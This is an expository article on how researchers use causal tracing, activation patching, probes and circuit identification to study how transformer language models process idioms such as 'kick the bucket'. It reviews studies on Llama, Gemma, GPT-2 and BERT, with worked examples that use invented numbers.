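# Causal tracing and circuit identification for idioms in transformer language models

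## Idioms, transformers and causal experiments

An idiom is a conventional phrase whose figurative meaning a reader cannot work out from the meanings of its words. For example, "kick the bucket" means "die". Language models, the neural networks that predict the next word of a text, recognise many such phrases, and a small body of research examines how they do it. Its main tool is causal tracing, in which researchers change some of the numbers inside a model while it processes a sentence and measure how the output changes. In circuit identification, they go further and try to find a small set of the model's parts, with the connections between them, that is enough to produce the behaviour.

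Most of the direct evidence comes from two studies. Oh, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, experimented mainly on Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, which has about one billion parameters, but also on three other models. Gomes (2025), in *Anatomy of an Idiom*, looked for circuits in Google's Gemma 2 2B using eight common English idioms. Both studies try to identify which words and components cause the model to arrive at one reading of a phrase rather than the other.

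### What makes a phrase non-compositional

Most phrases are compositional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) gives the usual principle that a complex expression's structure and the meanings of its constituents determine what it means. Two phrases must therefore mean the same thing if they have the same structure and their words match in meaning one for one. "A piece of cake" and "a slice of cake" nearly meet that condition, and they are nearly interchangeable as descriptions of food. Yet only "That was a piece of cake" can also mean "That was easy". Gomes similarly points out that "kicks the bucket" keeps the idiomatic meaning of dying, while "booted the bucket" loses it. A phrase is non-compositional when its meaning is not a function of its parts and how they combine, and speakers have to learn such a meaning for the phrase as a whole.

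The words in an idiom keep their ordinary meanings. "Kick the bucket" can still be read literally, which Nordmann and Jambazova (2016), in *Normative data for idiomatic expressions*, spell out as striking a pail with one's foot. Psychologists call the plausibility of an idiom's literal reading its literality, and they measure it by asking people for ratings. "Roll up your sleeves" scores high and "pay through the nose" scores low.

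People do not always reach an idiom's literal reading easily, even when it is plausible. In *Context and Literality in Idiom Processing*, Beck and Weber (2020) showed 40 American English speakers idioms in contexts that favoured either the figurative or the literal reading, and asked them to choose the meaning that fitted. For 11 idioms with high literality, the answers matched the context 98% of the time when it was figurative but only 52% of the time when it was literal. A strong tendency towards figurative readings would therefore not, by itself, distinguish a model from people.

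Idioms also differ in how much their words contribute to the figurative meaning. Nunberg, Sag and Wasow (1994), in *Idioms*, separated phrases such as "pull strings", whose conventional meaning is spread over the parts (the strings are something like connections, and pulling them is using them), from phrases such as "kick the bucket", where "bucket" contributes no part of the meaning "die". Psychologists treat the same property as a matter of degree and call it decomposability. People agree poorly about it. In Nordmann and Jambazova's samples, agreement between raters was between 0.1 and 0.4 for every property they measured, where 1 is perfect agreement and values under 0.67 count as unacceptable. Their meta-analysis of earlier studies found little or no relationship between literality and the other ratings. Selecting idioms for their usable literal readings therefore does not establish how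 much their words contribute to the figurative one.

### One sentence through a transformer

Llama and Gemma are decoder-only transformers, which take the text so far and assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Oh and colleagues use sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so", which stop just before a word that will show whether the idiom is meant figuratively or literally. "Old" or "sick" fits the figurative reading, in which the man dies, while "angry" or "mad" fits the literal one, in which he kicks a pail.

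Suppose that each word is one token, which gives nine positions. The idiom span, meaning the positions that the idiom occupies, runs from "kick" to "bucket". The model starts by looking up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token; in Gemma 2 2B the list has 2,304 entries. Every layer then updates the vector at each position by addition:

x(layer) = x(layer before) + attention output + MLP output

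A hidden state is the vector at one position after one layer. The residual stream is the running sum at that position from the first layer to the last. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself, where whatever a layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them deletes it. Because each contribution is a separate term in the sum, an experimenter can remove or replace one term and run the rest of the computation.

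The multilayer perceptron (MLP) output comes from a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. The network multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It cannot move information between positions, so the vector at "bucket" can reflect the verb "kick" only if an attention head brings that information over.

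Each attention layer contains several heads, eight in Gemma 2 2B, which work in parallel. A head computes three smaller vectors from the residual stream at every position: a query, a key and a value. To update position i, it takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at each position j that it may read, and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

weight of j at i = softmax over j ≤ i of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

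Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results. The head then adds up the value vectors in proportion to these weights, passes the result through an output matrix and adds it to the residual stream at i. If the query at "bucket" matches the key at "kick", the head copies information about "kick" to the "bucket" position. Elhage and colleagues stress that the queries and keys, which determine where a head reads, are separable from the values and output matrix, which determine what it copies. Some of the idiom experiments interfere with only one of these two parts.

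After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position, "so", by another matrix to get one number for each token in its vocabulary. A softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. The score for each reading is the sum of the probabilities of the words that suit it.

The condition j ≤ i in the formula means that a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The vectors at "kick" and "the" are therefore identical in every layer, whether the next word is "bucket" or "ball". After "kick the", a model may already rate "bucket" a likely continuation, but its vectors cannot yet reflect whether the word actually follows. The figurative reading can be complete only at "bucket" or later, so Gomes measures the meaning of each phrase at its final token. The architecture does not determine which of these positions combines the words into the idiom. The position of "because",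 or of the last "so", can attend to "kick" and "bucket" separately and could in principle combine them itself. Experiments are needed to find where this happens in a trained model.

### Knockout, patching and circuits

Measurements of hidden states can show that a vector contains information about a reading, but only an intervention can show that the model uses it. To plan interventions, researchers treat the model as a graph whose nodes are components, such as attention heads and MLP layers, and whose edges carry one component's output to another. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a circuit as a part of this graph that is responsible for some behaviour. Its example is a set of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They make up 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a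 token position. A circuit's faithfulness is the degree to which it reproduces the full model's score when everything outside the circuit is replaced.

A knockout replaces a component's output with zero or with an average over many sentences to test what the model loses without that component. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the usual level of the output they receive. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros and switched to averages, which keep whatever is constant across the sentences and erase what varies. However, the average can be a value that the component never produces. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of outputs that all lie on the circumference of a circle, so that their average is the centre. Part of the damage after a knockout may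 therefore come from the unusual replacement value.

Activation patching reduces that problem by taking the replacement from a real run. The experimenter runs the model on one sentence and saves the outputs of its components, then runs it on a second sentence and overwrites one component's output with the saved one. This tests whether the component carries the difference between the two sentences. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) cites the argument in favour of patching that zeros and averages both push the model too far from states that could actually occur.

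Many researchers also call activation patching "causal tracing". In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) advise against this name because others reserve it for a variant that adds random noise to the word vectors. Oh and colleagues use the term for both knockouts and patching.

Ordinary patching changes everything downstream of the component. Path patching sends the replaced output to only one chosen receiver, which tests whether one component acts on another directly. Suppose patching head A changes the output, and head B comes after A. A may work through B, or A may work directly while B only strengthens or weakens the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that path patching can distinguish these two arrangements, which look identical when one patches whole components.

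### Necessity and sufficiency

A component is necessary for a reading if removing its contribution breaks that reading, and sufficient if inserting its contribution produces the reading in a run that lacked it. Patching can test for either, depending on the direction of the patch. An example with invented numbers shows how much the two results can differ.

A hypothetical model gives "old", "sick" and similar words a total probability of 0.40 after "He would kick the bucket because he was so" and 0.10 after "He would lift the bucket because he was so". The "lift" version is the corrupted sentence, altered just enough to remove the figurative reading. Attention heads A and B in layer 1 each copy information about the verb to the "bucket" position. An MLP in layer 2, M, combines the verb and noun into a representation that favours "old" and "sick".

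| Component patched (all numbers invented) | Removal: output from the "lift" run placed in the "kick" run (0.40 before patching) | Insertion: output from the "kick" run placed in the "lift" run (0.10 before patching) |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Head B | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Heads A and B together | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| MLP M | 0.13 | 0.37 |

Removing A causes a drop of only 0.02, because B still supplies the verb. An experimenter who ran only removals would probably leave both heads out of the circuit. Inserting A recovers 0.23 of the 0.30 gap, so A is largely sufficient but not necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this arrangement to an OR gate, which switches on when either of its inputs is on.

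An AND gate, which needs both inputs, causes the opposite error. If the corrupted sentence is "He would lift the box because he was so", which changes the noun as well as the verb, inserting A's output brings "kick" to a position that holds "box". M then cannot combine "kick" with "bucket", so the score hardly changes. Inserting M's output still restores the idiomatic reading, because M had already received both words when the experimenter saved that output. The saved output of any late component likewise reflects everything that happened before it, so a successful insertion there is weak evidence of where the reading arose.

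Real models have this kind of redundancy. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that take over a task only when experimenters knock out the heads that normally perform it. Removing the original heads will then understate their importance. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) holds that patching identifies a component sufficient to shift the behaviour, while other components may be equally sufficient. It recommends testing in both directions as a practical step, but this does not amount to proof, because necessity is a claim about what the model would have done on a particular input without the component. Oh and colleagues test in both directions, treating a drop in score after a knockout as a sign of necessity and testing sufficiency by inserting outputs from an idiom sentence into a literal paraphrase.

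Even a patching result that holds in both directions shows something only about the sentences tested. Patching picks out whatever differs between the two runs, and "kick the bucket" differs from "lift the bucket" in the verb's literal meaning as well as in being an idiom. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, define a behaviour partly by the dataset, since the same component can act quite differently on other inputs. They also separate finding the parts that matter from explaining what those parts compute. For experiments on language, the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026) says a patching result should hold across different words and sentence templates before anyone treats it as more than a fact about particular prompts.

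## What hidden states show and what only an intervention can show

The first studies of idioms inside transformers mostly compared hidden states and attention weights without changing anything in the model. These comparisons only require an ordinary run of the model on each sentence, so they can cover thousands of phrases. They can show that a model represents an idiom in a distinctive way, but not whether the model uses that distinctive representation.

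### Similarity, attention and probes

One simple measurement is whether a sentence with an idiom gets a vector close to that of a literal paraphrase. Closeness usually means cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular:

cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|)

*How Are Idioms Processed Inside Transformer Language Models?* (2023) applied this measure to 838 English idioms in BERT, Multilingual BERT and DistilBERT. In these models, unlike in Llama, each position can also attend to later words, so the vector at "kick" can reflect that "bucket" follows. Each idiom had a sentence containing it ("I'm feeling under the weather today"), a paraphrase of that sentence ("I'm feeling unwell today") and two sentences that used one of its words literally ("Today's weather is nice").

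In every layer, the idiom sentences were closer to their own paraphrases than to random ones. When the study ranked all the paraphrases by similarity, the correct one ranked highest at layer 10 of 12 in BERT, layer 9 of 12 in Multilingual BERT and layer 5 of 6 in DistilBERT. This suggests that the figurative meaning forms in the later layers. However, a paraphrase often repeats the rest of the sentence, here "I'm feeling" and "today", and a random paraphrase usually does not. Because the study concatenated all the token vectors, shared words in the same positions raise the similarity even if the model has not recognised the idiom.

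A second comparison used single words. The vector for "bush" in "Don't beat around the bush" was less similar to the vector for "bush" in a literal sentence than the vectors from two literal uses were to each other. This held in every layer of all three models, and the difference was larger in deeper layers. The vector may differ because it encodes the figurative meaning, or only because the surrounding words are unusual for "bush".

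The study also measured attention weights. Other tokens attended less to a word in an idiom than to the same word in a literal sentence, which the study interpreted as a weaker link between the idiom and the rest of the sentence. But the average included attention from the idiom's own words, so it does not show where the drop came from. Attention weights show where a head reads but not what it copies, and they can change with further training. *Attention on Multiword Expressions* (Zaitova, Hirak and colleagues, 2025) found that, in six languages, BERT-type models spread their attention to idioms more evenly across layers after fine-tuning on tasks about meaning.

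A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as whether an idiom is figurative, from a hidden state. If it succeeds on idioms outside its training data, the hidden states contain the information in a form that is easy to extract. But the probe is not part of the model, and the model may never extract that information itself.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, found a gap between what probes detect in hidden states and how models perform. One of their tasks was to judge whether adding an adjective preserves an inference. For example, if the alleged thief was arrested, it does not follow that the thief was. Probes beat chance across the layers of Llama 2, CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and Gemma 2, and their results stayed fairly stable between versions of a model. Yet Gemma 2 2B's score on this task fell from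 78 to 30 out of 100 after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. They conclude that probing shows whether information is present but not whether the model uses it, and they recommend activation patching as a next step.

### The compositional residual

A more direct way to measure non-compositionality is to predict a phrase's vector from its words and see what is left over. This remainder is the compositional residual, which has nothing to do with the residual stream despite the name:

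r = h(phrase) − f(word vectors)

Here h(phrase) is the hidden state that represents the phrase, for example the one at its last token, and f is a rule for combining the vectors of the separate words. The example below uses invented numbers and vectors with two entries, takes f to be addition, and leaves out "the". The vectors are (2, 1) for "kick", (2, 0) for "ball" and (1, 2) for "bucket".

| Phrase | Prediction f | Hidden state h | Residual r | Length of r |
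|---|---|---|---|---|
| kick the ball | (4, 1) | (4, 2) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| kick the bucket | (3, 3) | (3, 7) | (0, 4) | 4 |

The idiom's residual r is four times as long, so the model represents "kick the bucket" less like the sum of its words than it does "kick the ball". But r does not show which components or earlier tokens caused the difference. One MLP that responds to "kick" and "bucket" together could have added (0, 4) to the running sum at "bucket", or four heads could have added (0, 1) each, and the subtraction would give the same r.

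Nor does the length of r show whether the model uses it. Suppose that a later component reads the hidden state by taking its dot product with a vector w. The result splits into two parts:

w · h = w · f + w · r

If w is (0, 1), the residual contributes 4. If w is (1, 0), it contributes 0, so the component gives the same output as for a perfectly compositional phrase. To find out which is true, an experimenter has to intervene, for instance by replacing (3, 7) with (3, 3) and running the rest of the model.

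In a decoder-only model, moreover, the residual at "bucket" is the same whether the sentence goes on to favour dying or kicking a pail.

The size of r also depends on the choice of f. Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, fitted several versions of f to 823,000 English phrases, using BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2. They split each phrase into a left part a and a right part b. A weighted sum plus a constant vector usually worked best:

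f(a, b) = α₁a + α₂b + β

In BERT, the weights were 12 for the left part and 20 for the right. Liu and Neubig then scored each phrase by the similarity between its predicted and actual vectors. To compare these scores with human judgements, they matched idioms with ordinary phrases of the same grammatical pattern and similar frequency, and three people rated 1,001 phrases for compositionality.

The scores hardly agreed with the ratings. The highest correlation was 0.19, for one way of extracting vectors from RoBERTa, and both correlations for GPT-2 were close to zero. When people rated an idiom as less compositional than its matched phrase, the best model's scores agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People rated "gravy train" among the least compositional phrases, while one set of RoBERTa scores put "advertisement revenue" near the bottom. Names of people and organisations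 also tended to score low. A large residual is therefore weak evidence that a phrase is an idiom.

Liu and Neubig suggest that the mismatch may arise because the models do not accurately distinguish compositional from non-compositional phrases. Dankers (2025), in *Memorisation meets compositionality in natural language processing*, raises the possibility that the scores instead do not adequately capture non-compositional meaning.

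These scores need careful interpretation because they depend on the choice of f and on how similar a model's vectors are overall. In *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025) tested six versions of f on 8,956 compounds such as "bookstore". With OpenAI's embedding model, the average similarity between the predicted and actual vectors was 0.61 for addition and 0.77 for ridge regression, a fitted linear rule, even though the compounds and their vectors were the same. With BERT, addition reached 0.89, but this means little because random pairs of compounds were also very similar. Liu and Neubig explain that the vectors of many language models crowd into a narrow cone, which makes almost all of them look similar.

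Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, predicted sentence vectors from the concepts in each sentence. An untrained BERT model reached a similarity of 0.988, and the result was just as high when they shuffled the pairs of sentences and concepts. They add that a prediction may fail because composition is non-linear, but also because the description leaves out components. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (He, 2024) rescales similarities and compares them with distractors, and finds that models do not yet represent idiomaticity accurately, even where raw similarities are high.

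Correlations with performance also leave the cause uncertain. *Memorization or Reasoning?* (2025) found, for every model and language it tested, that idioms the models interpreted correctly had higher compositionality scores than those they got wrong. It infers that models use the meanings of the parts. That may be right, but more compositional idioms could also be easier for another reason, such as appearing more often in the training data. *Rethinking the Idiomaticity Decomposability Hypothesis* (2026) changes an idiom's words and measures how the sentence's vector changes. This tests how the input affects the representation, but not how the representation affects the output.

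### Turning figurative translations literal

Translation shows whether a model reads an idiom figuratively or literally, because the two readings usually need different words in the other language. Dankers, Lucas and Titov studied this in *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?* (2022), using models that translate English into Dutch, German, Swedish, Danish, French, Italian and Spanish. Each model has an encoder that builds vectors for the English sentence and a decoder that writes the translation. The study used about 37,000 sentences containing 1,482 idioms from MAGPIE, a corpus that labels each idiom as figurative or literal in its context.

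A program labelled a translation as word for word if it contained a literal translation of one of the idiom's keywords, mostly nouns, and as a paraphrase otherwise. When the program labelled a figurative idiom's translation as a paraphrase, human annotators agreed in 75% to 88% of cases, depending on the language. The models translated 76% to 82% of figurative idioms word for word, so they usually failed to convey the figurative meaning.

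The hidden states and attention differed when the models did paraphrase. In the encoder, the words of a paraphrased figurative idiom attended more to each other and less to the surrounding sentence than the words of a literal phrase did. The pattern remained when Dankers and colleagues compared only idioms that occurred in both senses and with both kinds of translation, so it was not simply a difference between sets of idioms. The decoder attended less to the idiom's noun and more to the marker that ends the English sentence. Dankers later noted in a thesis that other researchers had since found related patterns in text that is hard to translate, so these patterns may not be specific to idioms.

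Probes could also tell figurative from literal uses, and they did so better in higher layers. Dankers and colleagues then used probes to intervene, with a method called amnesic probing:

1. They trained a linear classifier to separate idioms that the model paraphrased from those it translated word for word. The classifier relies on one direction, w, in the hidden states.
2. They removed this direction from each hidden state h by computing h′ = h − (w · h / |w|²) w. The new vector has a dot product of zero with w, so this classifier can no longer use it.
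3. They repeated the procedure until they had 50 classifiers, because other directions may contain the same information.
4. They ran the translation model again while removing all these directions from the idiom's hidden states in the lower layers of the encoder.

Many paraphrases became literal. For example, the Dutch model had translated "we don't see eye to eye" with a phrase meaning "we don't agree", and after the intervention it wrote a phrase about eyes. On average, the intervention made between 27% (Swedish) and 40% (Spanish) of an idiom's paraphrases literal. The changed translations otherwise stayed close to the originals, so the intervention had not simply broken the model.

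This is causal evidence that the removed information mattered, but a control experiment makes it hard to say what that information was. Dankers and colleagues trained another set of probes to predict whether an idiom's words were common or rare, and removed those directions instead. Between 27% and 34% of paraphrases then became literal, and for German and Swedish the rate was the same as with the original probes. The intervention is therefore better evidence that figurative translations are easily disrupted than that the models have a separate signal for figurativeness.

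Attention within the idiom also fell after the intervention, and Dankers and colleagues take this as confirmation that attention and paraphrasing are causally connected. But the intervention changed the hidden states, which could have affected attention and the translation separately. Testing for a causal connection would require changing the attention alone.

Most paraphrases remained after the removal. According to Dankers's thesis, this may be because linear classifiers miss part of the information or because the decoder recovers it from elsewhere.

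### Recalling the last word of an idiom

To study memory, Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, looked for idioms that a model can complete only if it has memorised them. They required the last word to be the only correct continuation whatever the context, and to be predictable only from the whole of the preceding phrase. "Crying over spilt" qualifies because someone using general knowledge might continue with "water" or "juice", and only someone who knows the idiom would choose "milk". "It's raining cats and" fails the second requirement because "cats" alone suggests "dogs".

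The IDIOMEM dataset contains 814 idioms from existing datasets and a website, left after filtering out 55.7% of those collected. Most of the discarded idioms had fewer than four words, which was too short because an opening such as "break a" has many continuations. The filters also removed idioms whose last word several models could predict from a fragment, and idioms such as "boys will be boys", whose last word resembles an earlier one. A model counts as having memorised an idiom if it predicts the last word correctly. GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, had memorised 364 of the 814 idioms, and the smaller of two BERT models had memorised 230.

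To follow a prediction through the layers, Haviv and colleagues used a technique widely known as the logit lens. It applies the model's output matrix E after every layer and not just after the last:

p(layer) = softmax(E · h(layer))

This gives the words the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. Like a probe, it reads the hidden state but does not show what later layers do with it.

Predictions for memorised idioms developed in two phases. In the first, candidate promotion, the eventual answer rose from a rank in the thousands to the top of the list while its probability stayed low (still under 0.1 at layer 20 in GPT-2 large). In the second, confidence boosting, the probability climbed steeply and ended above 0.6 on average. For idioms the model had not memorised, and for ordinary text from Wikipedia, the phases were much less distinct and the final probability was about 0.2. Part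 of that gap is expected because ordinary text allows many continuations.

Haviv and colleagues then tested the roles of the layers by intervening in GPT-2 medium. The output of an MLP layer is a sum of a few thousand fixed vectors v, each multiplied by a weight m that depends on the input:

MLP output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

For 100 memorised idioms, they set some of these weights to zero in up to three consecutive layers at a time. One version removed the ten largest contributions in each layer, and the other removed everything else. Removing all but the top ten in the first layer changed the predicted word for every idiom. The effect fell steeply over the first ten layers and more slowly after that. In the upper layers, the intervention rarely changed the word, although it lowered the model's confidence. Removing the top ten had a marked effect only in the first layer.

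The intervention supports the conclusion that early MLP layers are needed to recall these idioms, but it is weaker evidence that the idioms are stored there. All 100 test cases were memorised idioms, so the result does not show whether the same damage would also have disrupted ordinary predictions. Early layers also have general functions, such as assembling words from several tokens. The two phases are not specific to idioms, since Haviv and colleagues also found them when GPT-2 medium completed factual statements such as "The native language of Jean Marais is French".

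Recalling an idiom's last word is also a different task from choosing between its literal and figurative readings. The model predicts the last word before it appears, when the figurative meaning can't yet be complete. A model could learn that "milk" follows "crying over spilt" without learning that the phrase is about pointless regret. IDIOMEM is poorly suited to studying the choice between readings because its length rule excludes "kick the bucket", and Haviv and colleagues left out idioms from MAGPIE that often occur in a literal sense. Gomes cites their work as evidence that models store idioms in the weights of early layers. Oh and colleagues later knocked out early layers in Llama and scored the two readings directly.

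### Choosing evidence for a question

| Question | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|
| Does the model represent the phrase differently from a literal one? | Cosine similarity or the compositional residual, compared with random phrases and with literal phrases of similar frequency and grammar |
| Do the hidden states contain information about the reading? | A probe, tested on idioms that were not in its training data |
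| At which layer does a particular word become the leading prediction? | The logit lens |
| Does the model need a component or a piece of information? | A knockout or amnesic probing, with a control that removes something unrelated |
| Can a component's output bring about the figurative reading? | Activation patching from an idiom sentence into a literal one |
| Does one component act directly on another? | Path patching |
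| Does a component affect the choice between two readings? | Any of these interventions, with a separate score for each reading |

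## Preparing the sentences and the score

To run a knockout or patching experiment, researchers need a sentence containing the idiom, something to compare it with, and a score for how figuratively the model reads it. These choices limit what the experiment can find. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a patching study of multiple-choice questions, notes that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". Oh and colleagues replace the whole idiom with a paraphrase and score the model's next-word predictions, while Gomes replaces one word of the idiom and scores a vector in the middle of the model.

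### Paraphrases and next-word probabilities

Oh and colleagues prepared their data in four steps:

1. They took 245 idioms from a 1993 psycholinguistic study by Cronk, Lima and Schweigert, choosing idioms that people had rated high in literality.
2. They put each idiom into a frame such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". The pronoun varies, some sentences leave out "would", and the last word can also be "too", "a" or "the". Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than the ones they tested, then wrote a figurative paraphrase ("He would die because he was so") and a literal one ("He would kick the container because he was so").
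3. They ran the larger model on both paraphrases and compared its predictions for the next word. The 20 words that the figurative paraphrase favoured most became the figurative list, and the 20 that the literal paraphrase favoured most became the literal list.
4. They generated context sentences that settle the reading in advance. "His breath rattled after every step" suggests dying, and "The vending machine ate his coins" suggests kicking a container.

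The listed words are reasons for the action, so they indicate its meaning only indirectly. For example, "old" is not part of the meaning of "kick the bucket".

Step 3 uses logits, the numbers that the model computes for each token before the softmax turns them into probabilities:

Δz(v) = z(v after the figurative paraphrase) − z(v after the literal paraphrase)

Within one sentence, the softmax divides every token's value by the same total, so ranking tokens by Δz gives the same order as ranking them by the ratio of each token's two probabilities. A word that rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand ranks above a word that rises from 5% to 20%. Oh and colleagues mention no minimum probability, so a list may include words that add almost nothing to the score and omit common words that would suit the reading.

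Each sentence s then gets a figurative score F and a literal score L, which are sums over the two lists:

F(s) = Σ p(c | s) over the 20 figurative words c

L(s) = Σ p(c | s) over the 20 literal words c

The effect of an intervention is the change in each score:

ΔF = F(after) − F(before)

ΔL = L(after) − L(before)

A negative ΔF indicates that the component is necessary for the figurative reading. Oh and colleagues take a positive ΔF to mean that the component is unnecessary for that reading or inhibits it. The example below has three words in each list instead of 20.

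| Next word (all numbers invented) | No intervention | Knockout A | Knockout B |
|---|---|---|---|
| old | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| sick | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| weak | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| F | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| angry | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.015 |
| mad | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| bored | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.005 |
| L | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| ΔF | | −0.14 | −0.18 |
| ΔL | | +0.08 | −0.09 |
| F / L | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |

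Knockout A shifts the model from the figurative reading to the literal one. The figurative words lose 0.14 in probability, of which 0.08 goes to the literal words and 0.06 to words on neither list. Knockout B lowers F even more, but it cuts every listed word to a quarter of its probability, so the figurative words stay twice as likely as the literal ones. B may have damaged the model's predictions in general. ΔF alone would make the component removed in B look more important for the idiom than the one removed in A.

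### Single-word swaps and a meaning sentence

Gomes uses three kinds of sentence for each idiom: an idiom sentence ("That was a piece of cake"), corrupted sentences ("That was a slice of cake") and a meaning sentence ("That was easy"). A replacement word has to meet three conditions:

- Its embedding, the vector that the model looks up before any layer runs, is close to that of the original word, and the literal meaning hardly changes.
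- The syntax stays the same.
- The figurative meaning disappears. "Booted" can therefore replace "kicked", but "kicks" cannot.

Few words meet all three. Embeddings can be used to find candidates, but a person still has to choose among them. Most of the 40 tokens closest to "piece" in Gemma 2's embeddings are other forms of the word, such as "pieces" and "PIECE", or translations, such as the Italian "pezzo" and the German "Stück". Gomes judged "chunk" and "slice" the most suitable, but they ranked only 29th and 39th, with cosine similarities of 0.32 and 0.28, and "peace" ranked above "slice".

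Gomes swapped two words in each of eight idioms and tried two replacements for each word:

| Idiom sentence | Swaps for the first word | Swaps for the second word | Meaning sentence | Layer scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He kicked the bucket | booted, punched | buckets, pail | He died | 4 |
| That was a piece of cake | chunk, slice | cupcake, pie | That was easy | 4 |
| He hit the sack | struck, shot | sacks, bag | He went to sleep | 5 |
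| It's not rocket science | missile, spaceship | scientist, physics | It's not difficult | 4 |
| You missed the boat | skipped, lost | boats, sailboat | You missed the opportunity | 4 |
| I'm pulling your leg | pushing, grabbing | legs, arm | I'm kidding you | 4 |
| She is under the weather | in, over | climate, rain | She is feeling ill | 5 |
| He faced the music | confronted, encountered | musical, songs | He faced the consequences | 5 |

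Some of these swaps meet the conditions better than others. "It's not rocket scientist" is ungrammatical, and "It's not rocket physics" may still suggest that something is easy. Gomes uses several swaps because a single replacement may be too similar to the original in some embedding directions to reveal every component. A very different replacement, such as an unrelated foreign word, would make almost every component look important. The final circuit for an idiom includes every component that any of its swaps revealed, so one poor swap can add components that have nothing to do with the idiom.

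The score is the cosine similarity between the idiom sentence S and the meaning sentence M at a middle layer, using only the vector x at each sentence's last token:

score(S) = cos(x(S), x(M))

For "a piece of cake", the score at layer 4 is about 0.6, while the corrupted versions reach at most about 0.45. In later layers, the scores for the idiom and the corrupted versions rise together, so Gomes measures at the layer where the gap stops growing. A score of 1 is unlikely because "a piece of cake" sometimes refers to actual cake.

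Gomes measures in the middle of the model because the figurative meaning may not affect the next word. After "That was a piece of cake", a full stop is likely under either reading. Stopping at layer 4 or 5 also saves computation.

Two of the meaning sentences share a key word with their idiom. Replacing "missed" with "skipped" in "You missed the boat" breaks the idiom, but it also removes a word the sentence shares with "You missed the opportunity", and that alone could lower the similarity. Comparing "You skipped the boat" with "You skipped the opportunity" would show how much the shared word contributes.

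### Choosing what replaces the idiom

Patching misses any processing that the two runs share. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these sentences finds components that distinguish the two leaders, but not components that recognise a political leader or identify that the answer should be a country. Similarly, swapping "piece" for "slice" misses any processing that the two words share, such as recognising a portion of food, even if the idiom depends on it.

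The choice of word to swap also matters. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, returned to the task in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence about Mary and John with "Mary". Three attention heads copy the right name to the output. Patching missed most of these heads when they corrupted only the second "John", but almost every version of patching found all three when they corrupted the first mentions of both names. They recommend corrupting different tokens in turn, and Gomes does this by swapping both key words of each idiom.

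A literal paraphrase removes the figurative reading more reliably than a swap does, but it changes more of the sentence. It can also be odd. For "They let him off the hook", Llama 3.3 70B wrote "They removed him from fishing tackle". Vectors from a run on such a sentence may reflect its strangeness as much as its literal meaning.

A figurative paraphrase has the opposite weakness. If the model already reads "kick the bucket" as "die", it predicts similar next words for both sentences, which leaves little difference for patching to trace. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software package for finding and testing circuits, warns users who try to discover a circuit with paraphrases that keep the answer the same. It reserves them for checking whether a finished circuit still works when the wording changes. A figurative paraphrase is more useful for idioms that the model leaves ambiguous, because it can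 still shift the prediction towards the figurative words.

Adding random noise to the word vectors avoids having to find a replacement. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with word replacement on facts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", where the replacement was another landmark. They restored the MLP outputs of GPT-2 XL five layers at a time to see which layers brought back the right answer. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak hardly stood out with word replacement. When they varied the number of layers restored at once, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with word replacement.

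Zhang and Nanda found signs that noise disrupts the model, though they do not conclude that the results with noise are illusory. In the Mary and John task, the three copying heads normally give the correct name 58% of their attention. After a word replacement, the heads attended in the same way, with the names reversed. After noise, they gave 26% to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the earlier heads that guide the copying heads brought the model to 1.04 after word replacement but only to 0.49 after noise, on a scale where 1 is full recovery. Zhang and Nanda recommend noise only where no suitable replacement has the same number of tokens.

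Another drawback of noise is that it destroys an idiom's words along with its figurative meaning. Patching after adding noise to "bucket" would also find the components that recognise a bucket in any sentence.

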